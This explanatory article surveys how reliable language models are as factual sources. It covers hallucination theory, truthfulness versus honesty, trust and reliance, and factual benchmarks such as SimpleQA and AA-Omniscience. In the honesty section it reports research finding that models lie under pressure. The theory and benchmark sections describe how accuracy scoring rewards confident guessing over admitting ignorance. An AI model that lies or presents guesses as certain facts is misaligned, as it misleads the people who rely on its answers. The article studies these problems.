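# Language models as factual oracles: how reliable their answers are and how far to trust them

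## What relying on a language model for facts involves

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask these chatbots factual questions, such as the year of a battle, the side effects of a medicine or the deadline for a form. Many then act on the answer without looking further. A source is a factual oracle for a person who treats its answer as settling a factual question and doesn't check further. The term applies whether or not the source is reliable enough to be used this way.

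Language models answer many factual questions correctly. They also produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact, and these usually look just like correct answers. Sometimes a model abstains, which means it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". How far people can sensibly rely on a model for facts depends on how often each of these happens, and that varies a great deal with the question.

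### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, and the task is always the same: given the words so far, predict the next one. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1},\dots,w_1)$$

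To write an answer, a language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look anything up at any step. It states a fact correctly when training has made the right word a likely continuation.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave unfinished sentences to BERT, an early model that Google had trained to fill in hidden words. For the city where the composer Adolphe Adam died, BERT gave Paris (correct) a probability of about 61% and London 3%. For the birthplace of another composer, Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome and Florence (correct) about 17% each and Naples 15%. A program that had to name a city would still name one in the second case, and a reader who saw only the answer "Rome" could not tell that it was less certain than "Paris".

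Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Reliable Knowledge Bases?* that a conventional database typically returns an empty result when it lacks an entry. A language model, by contrast, always has some probability distribution over next words. The probability should concentrate on one answer if training covered the fact, but otherwise it spreads out, and asking again may produce a different answer.

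After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with three more, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, until it responds helpfully. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, describes this second stage, called post-training, as an increasingly important source of improvement. Post-training also affects the tone of the model's answers and how readily it declines to answer.

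The idea that a language model could serve as a store of facts took hold with the paper by Petroni and colleagues. A knowledge base holds facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), which somebody has to extract from text, often with a series of error-prone programs. Petroni and colleagues instead turned triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether a model's top guess was the missing word. The largest BERT model averaged 32.3% across 41 kinds of relation, about the same as a system built to extract facts from Wikipedia sentences. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, but 1.4% on birth dates. They warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" any sentence. Later work supported some of that concern. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review,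 reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt.

### Recalling a fact and reading it from a page

Current models store far more facts than BERT did, and the bottleneck has moved from storing facts to recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated the facts a model has stored from those it can produce on request, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. It counted as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. The questions covered the fact in two directions, with two wordings for each. One direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

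GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering directly. When models wrote out intermediate reasoning first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. The best models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

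Users' error rates would differ from these, because the test required correct answers to all four questions, while a user asks one, and because it drew on Wikipedia, the text a model is most likely to have learned well. The result still shows that a correct answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly.

Many assistants can now search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that input. Answering without search or documents is called closed-book answering. With search, errors can instead come from a poor page, or from the model misreading a good one or mixing it with something half-recalled, but the user may get a link to open.

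A model that is good at recalling facts may not be good at reading them from a text, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests recall, search and faithfulness to a supplied document separately, along with a fourth test on images. Its headline score is the average of all four, so readers can't tell from that score whether a model is good at recall or at reading.

### Lookup questions and open-ended questions

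Questions differ at least as much as models do. A lookup question has one short, checkable answer that is the same whoever asks. An open-ended question, usually a request for advice, needs an answer that depends on selection, judgement or the asker's situation. Four features help to classify a question, and four examples show how they work.

| Question | One checkable answer? | Depends on time or place? | Depends on the asker? | Can leaving something out mislead? |
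|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did a certain famous person die? | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| Can I still register to vote in this county? | Yes, once the details are fixed | Yes, on both | Yes | Yes |
| Does this symptom need a doctor? | Sometimes, often only in hindsight | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, dangerously |
| Should I take this job? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking what year a person died is about as clear-cut as a question gets, but a model that finished training before the death needs a search to find the date.

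The voting question has a yes-or-no answer that an election office can confirm, and most people would type it as a lookup question. It isn't one by the definition above, because the answer can change from one day to the next and depends on the asker's age, citizenship and address, and in some states on a criminal record. Deadlines in the United States differ between states and often between registering online, by post and in person, and some states accept new voters on election day. A reply that the online deadline has passed may be true and still keep someone from voting, if it omits that the county office takes forms until Friday.

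When someone asks a language model about a symptom, the most important facts may be ones they have not mentioned, such as their age, a pregnancy, or a drug they took that morning. A good doctor would ask about these. An answer about headaches can also be accurate in everything it says and still do harm by leaving out the one warning sign that means the person needs an ambulance.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements among the areas without clear benchmarks for a correct answer. A life choice can involve facts that can be looked up, such as the local income tax rate, but a model may get all of them right and still give poor advice.

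Benchmarks of factual accuracy mostly use questions like those in the top row, because a program can grade a question only if it has one answer. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change over time, and dropped a fact if any question about it drew several answers or needed clarification. They began with 5,000 candidates that software had already screened for ambiguity, and about 2,200 survived this strict filter. Even allowing for that strictness, clean lookup questions take work to find, and a score on them is a poor guide to how a model will do on the voting question and an even poorer one for the job.

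### Truthfulness and honesty

People who ask whether they can trust a model often run together two properties that Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pull apart. A truthful system states only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes. They add a third term, undeluded, for a system that believes only what is true:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S))$$
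$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S))$$

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone isn't enough, because an honest system can be sincerely wrong. A system that has no beliefs and never states anything would count as honest, truthful and free of false beliefs, so any useful standard also has to count how many questions a system answers.

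Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also argue that honesty leaves a loophole, since a system rewarded both for being honest and for stating some convenient falsehood can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures something close to a model's beliefs, though whether models have beliefs at all is disputed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues treated a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then asked about the same fact under pressure, for instance by requesting a press statement that a falsehood would improve, and counted a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of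 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a later evaluation for Dutch government use, GPT-5 also scored highest for factuality and lowest for honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that rewarding true answers need not produce an honest system.

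Neither definition covers the voting reply that omits the county office. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses a similar example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true and she believes it, but she has still deceived John, because she went on a date with Valentino the night before.

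Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty requires cooperating with the listener, which includes giving as much information as the exchange calls for. Evans and colleagues describe much the same standard as "broad" truthfulness, which forbids misleading with true statements and asks for openness about the limits of one's knowledge, but they set it aside as too vague to enforce. The narrow version is nearly enough for a question about a death year but falls well short for the one about the symptom. The test by Ren and colleagues would not help with the symptom either, because it counts only outright falsehoods.

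Someone relying on a model's answer cares first that it is true. The model's honesty starts to matter when that person asks how sure it is. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The spec describes intended behavior, and testing is needed to find out whether models follow it.

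### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed decades of work on how people use machines and distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the case of a language model means acting on its answer.

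People are more likely to rely on a language model if they trust it, but time, workload and effort matter too. A student with ten minutes left may copy an answer she half doubts. A pharmacist may trust a model completely and still look up the dose because the rules require it.

Not everyone defines trust as an attitude. A much-cited 1995 definition by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us* reconciles the two by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use a stricter philosophical definition, in which trusting someone involves believing that they have a commitment to meet. On that view, people can trust only what it makes sense to treat as a person, and they merely rely on everything else. Researchers can mostly avoid this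 dispute in experiments because they can record what people do.

The vocabulary for misplaced reliance comes from accidents with machines. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators, in contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named trusting automation too much misuse and trusting it too little disuse. For language models, the usual terms are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

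Lee and See also call trust calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. This differs from a model's own calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. They say trust has functional specificity when it varies with the particular job. This is harder to achieve with a chatbot than with an autopilot, which has a handful of separate modes. A chatbot takes questions about a death year and a voting deadline in the same box and answers both in the same even tone, so the user gets little help in telling the jobs apart. Someone who has checked twenty dates and found them all correct has evidence mainly about the chatbot's reliability on dates, not on other kinds of question.

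One problem with these definitions is that they depend only on whether each answer turned out to be right. A person who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, even if the source had been right the previous ninety-nine times and checking would have taken all afternoon. The definitions also require that somebody knows the right answer. Nobody does in the case of the job offer, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in such cases and may matter more.

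## Statistical theory: why models state falsehoods

The best-known theory of which questions language models tend to get wrong comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the Nature article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared in September 2025. Three of its four authors were OpenAI employees during the work.

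They claim that learning to predict text leads a model to produce some falsehoods, even if every document it learns from is true. They also claim that the benchmarks on which developers compete reward guessing, which works against later efforts to remove those falsehoods.

### Generating text and judging it

A model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this idea by turning generation into the yes-or-no question of whether a response is valid.

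The set of all plausible texts splits into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$, where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the number of texts in each. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, assigns a probability $\hat p(x)$ to every text $x$. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier than in reality.

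Now give the model a quiz. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors drawn at random. The model's answer counts as "valid" if $\hat p(x)$ exceeds $1/|E|$ and as "error" otherwise. Nobody trained it for this quiz, but its probabilities are all it needs to take it. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of items it gets wrong. Then for any base model

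$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model generates texts it rates above the cutoff and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from how the quiz weights errors. An error that the model misclassifies as valid has weight $1/(2|E|)$ in the quiz, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that weight. Valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability also count as mistakes in the quiz. If $\delta$ is small, the model must assign the probability missing from those texts to other low-probability texts. Valid texts among these can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest goes to errors.

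Birthdays make a good example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the quiz and has $\delta = 0.01$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2(0.10) - \frac{1}{364} - 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.187$$

At least 18.7% of the birthdays the model generates will be false. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid response lowers this bound only to 18.5%. For a model that does no better than a coin toss on the quiz, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$ and the bound rises to almost 99%.

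The argument depends on $\delta$ being small, which there is good reason to expect in a base model. Training minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the cutoff, and suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all of them by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the total is still 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the training loss is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not yet minimised it.

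A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns the model's internal probabilities, not the confidence a chatbot states to a user, and a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have $\delta = 0$ without encoding any facts. A model can also avoid false statements entirely by always replying "I don't know". Because that reply is rare in the training data, the model's $\delta$ is close to 1, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero.

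### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can reject "Greatings" without having seen that particular mistake. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess.

Kalai and colleagues study this case with a stylised model in which every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed list. The key step of the proof, given in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is that if the training data never gave the answer to a question, the trained model cannot depend on that answer. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were drawn after training, and the model's judgements on that question will be right half the time on average, whatever they are. The error rate is therefore about as large as the share of questions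 whose answers the model has never seen.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate that share. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the fraction of items so far that have appeared exactly once, called the singleton rate. Suppose that of every ten birthday mentions in a large body of text, five are of Einstein's birthday, three are of Marie Curie's, and two are of birthdays mentioned only once in the text. The singleton rate is then 20%, so about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays that are not in the text.

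With a singleton rate sr and $N$ training examples, the theorem says that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% minus $\delta$. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts occur once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (With only 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.9, so the bound is empty.) Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method with $\delta = 0$ whose error rate in the same example would be at most about 20.1%, so in this simplified world the bound is nearly exact.

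Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors, and in practice models rarely make them.

The learning method in the proof memorises every answer it has seen, even if only once, and errs on the ones it has never seen. The number of facts seen exactly once (singletons) only helps estimate how many were never seen. The theorem assumes that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them, so a user who often asks about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

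Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler bound, without questions or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) still takes it as a starting point. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied the share of facts that occurred exactly once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share here because miscalibration also rose.

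Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies. In one of them, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Repetition deliberately miscalibrates a model by making it overconfident about the repeated examples, and under the theory a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

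These results support the direction of the relationship, but only in models far smaller than current chatbots. The support also isn't fully independent, because the journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

### Models that fit the facts badly

Invented references don't fit the singleton account. A typical article is listed on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other articles' reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Yet chatbots have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a model that represents the facts poorly, however often they appear in its training data.

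Their simplest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chooses each word from the two before it. Someone asks it to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both times it has only "out of" to go on, so it must be wrong at least half the time, and more training text won't change that. In general, let $C$ be the number of choices and $\text{opt}(G)$ the lowest misclassification rate that any model of type $G$ could reach on the quiz. With one right answer and no option to abstain,

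$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(G)$$

For the trigram model $C=2$ and $\text{opt}(G)=\tfrac12$, which gives one half.

Letter counting is a more recent example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Its input is tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K), not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

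The explanation for why models garble references is an inference by elimination, because the article doesn't count how often references appear in training data or test why models get them wrong. The explanation does fit the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between storing a fact and recalling it.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse how a model can also fit badly because it has too little memory. They imagine a model that gives every plausible claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. It should give high scores to a set of random facts. All other claims count as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen. With enough memory, it could score every claim correctly.

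Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among the possible claims, a model with too little memory does best under the usual training loss by giving every fact the same high score, and giving that score to a fraction $q$ of the false claims too. Forgetting some facts or becoming vaguely unsure about all of them is not optimal. The memory needed per fact is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so with 10 bits per fact, the model would be as certain of about one false claim in a thousand as it is of the true ones. That is a lot of false claims if there are many possible ones. In one of their experiments, the facts were 10,000 thirteen-digit ID numbers out of 10 trillion possible ones, so a thousandth would be about 10 billion false numbers.

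Small transformers trained on random strings of letters gave some false strings scores as high as the true ones. Versions of a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on random ID numbers and real ISBNs, used an amount of memory within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for the errors they made.

This result limits abstention, because no confidence cutoff can remove a false claim and keep a true one with the same score. A stricter rule for answering only replaces hallucinations with refusals. Looking facts up helps, because they no longer have to fit inside the model. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how much memory those models have for arbitrary facts. Leading models had room for nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so the limit probably matters mainly for more obscure facts.

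### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

After the first stage of training, developers use several techniques that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common ways of scoring models work against these techniques.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that has probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore scores better on average whenever $q$ is above zero, and even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply, such as "I don't know", may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

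The resulting scores can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini scored higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 76.8% of the full set wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. Among the answers they gave, 79% of o4-mini's were false, compared with 57% of GPT-5-mini's.

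Simple arithmetic shows that guessing maximises accuracy, but the claim that this explains why hallucinations persist is about how companies choose between models. OpenAI employees are well placed to know how those choices are made, but the article gives no records of them.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts from an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering then earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average, which is above zero when

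$$q \;>\; t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, it is zero. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty whose threshold is $t$. The same formula applies to a person deciding whether to act on an answer without checking it, if $L$ is the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one.

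Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's engineering entrance exam. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator, and a model can't set the right level of caution unless it is given the penalty. With the rule stated, a good model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back otherwise.

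### The experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. They compared each model's ordinary answers with the answers it gave under a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

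The results below are for questions that included no scoring rule. Each share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores, so it may be off by about a point.

| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Error share of answers, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
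| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some right ones, because two answers can disagree when the first is right. This lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check.

When the question included the rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The result at zero penalty deserves less weight because the procedure was different. The model was instructed always to guess, and the check picked the better of the two answers instead of making the model abstain.

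With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that refused every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the instructions had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. SimpleQA asks about obscure matters, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, so these error rates don't show how often the models err on everyday questions. The overconfidence is more worrying, because obscure questions are the ones on which a user needs the model to hold back.

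The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a useful safeguard looks like an improvement. It involved no retraining, so it can't show that leaderboards with penalties would lead to models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. An assistant that behaves well under explicit rules might still guess when someone asks a question without stating any.

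### Which systems the bound covers

The chatbots people use have had much more training beyond text prediction, and the bound constrains them less. Kalai and colleagues write in the first version that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can also make $\delta$ large. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

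The same version describes the analysis as applying to models that reason or search. The inequality holds for any system that produces responses according to a probability distribution. But $\delta$ need not be small for a search assistant, and a search can supply a fact that was missing from training, so the bound is a poor guide to how often such an assistant errs. The argument about scoring applies much better, because a system graded on accuracy still scores best by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

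The theorem already allows for training text that includes "I don't know", so adding more of it to a base model's training text would not necessarily solve the problem. A base model learns to express ignorance about as often as the people who wrote that text, but the facts they didn't know are different from the facts missing from the model. When asked for a birthday that was not in the training text, the learning method in the proof abstains at the usual rate for that question and otherwise picks a date at random.

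Giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it puts on statements that were not in its training data. They assume that true statements are very rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the data shows which unseen statements are true. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true. A model that puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements will then almost certainly put nearly all of that 10% on false ones, regardless of its calibration. Unlike one of the earlier bounds, theirs doesn't weaken as the training data grow, though a model trained on more data might have a lower innovation rate.

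The second assumption holds for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The theory is therefore much more informative to users about lookup questions with arbitrary answers than about questions the model can work out.

The theory is also of little help with open-ended questions. Kalai and colleagues can fit a request for a biography into their framework by counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so one wrong date counts the same as an invented career. Their definition of an error is based only on the question and the response, so it misses errors that depend on what the user meant. Their example is someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The voter who hears about the online deadline but not the county office has a similar problem.

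### Inevitable or negligible

Headlines about hallucination being unavoidable often rest on a different kind of theorem, from *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). They use diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class, including each model at every stage of its training, and all possible questions. They then define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's reply, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead has to differ from the replies of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

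Xu and colleagues prove that every computable model fails to match some possible set of correct answers, regardless of its design and how much data it has seen. Their theorem gives no error rate, and it counts any output except the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". They argue that the theorem applies to real models because the formal world they define is part of the real one. This is the weak step, since they constructed the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or drug doses are arranged that way.

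Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. They point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose each whole number $i$, starting from 1, is drawn with probability $1/2^i$. The numbers above 20 form an infinite set, but the chance of drawing any of them is about one in a million. They then prove that, for any set of correct answers, some training method makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, given enough data.

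The method in the proof is a rote memoriser, which stores every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. Its training data must contain correct answers, with questions appearing as often as they will in use. For questions of up to 17 characters in an alphabet of 27, the formula requires more than $10^{25}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues use the memoriser to argue that real models hallucinate because of their data or algorithm rather than diagonalisation, and don't propose building it.

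That conclusion is compatible with the singleton bound. The memoriser succeeds because its data eventually cover nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. By then hardly any facts are singletons, so the bound of Kalai and colleagues also falls towards zero. Real training data are far from that level of coverage for birthdays in obituaries or remarks in town meeting minutes, and they can't contain a registration deadline that a county changed last week.

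## Tests of short factual questions

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that models will make errors on facts that rarely appear in their training text, but it doesn't give an error rate for the chatbots people use. Researchers measure this rate by giving models closed-book tests and comparing the responses with answers they already have.

### How researchers build and grade the questions

In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA, the benchmark that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment. People wrote the questions, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. A question stayed in the set only if a second person independently arrived at the same answer. The writers aimed for questions that GPT-4, then a leading model, got wrong. A grading program marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

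One of SimpleQA's measures is the percentage of attempted questions that a model gets right, which is 100% minus the percentage of its answers that are wrong. A model could score 100% by correctly answering one easy question and declining the rest, so this measure means little without the model's accuracy across all questions. Wei and colleagues also suggested a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer.

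Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *AA-Omniscience*, around that penalty. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. When the test launched in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

Writing that many questions by hand is slow, so Jackson and colleagues had a program built on GPT-5 draft them from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revise or discard its own drafts. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than about Python. The researchers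 also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

The instructions tell the model to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model compares the response with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

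The grading of borderline answers depends on the instructions given to the grader. If a model says it doesn't know but names two candidates, one of them right, the answer is graded "not attempted". Giving a software version as 1.5 when the reference is 1.5.0 is graded "incorrect". The instructions are also inconsistent, since 1.75 metres is marked correct for a height of 1.73 metres even though numbers are supposed to match to the last significant figure. Such cases probably change a model's total very little, but they show that the grader has some discretion even when the answer is a single number.

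Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The test has three main measures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rules in the instructions, but these instructions don't give the size of the penalty. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

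By October 2026 leading models could answer many of the questions, and Artificial Analysis released version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and repaired some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set of 3,000 questions than on the old one, although the models haven't changed.

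### One set of answers, three error rates

The leader on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The leaderboard's summary doesn't give the share of wrong answers, but anyone can work it out. Write $A$ for accuracy and $N$ for the net score divided by 100:

$$\text{wrong, as a share of all responses}=A-N=0.79-0.67=12\%$$

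$$\text{wrong, as a share of answers given}=\frac{A-N}{2A-N}=\frac{0.12}{0.91}\approx 13\%$$

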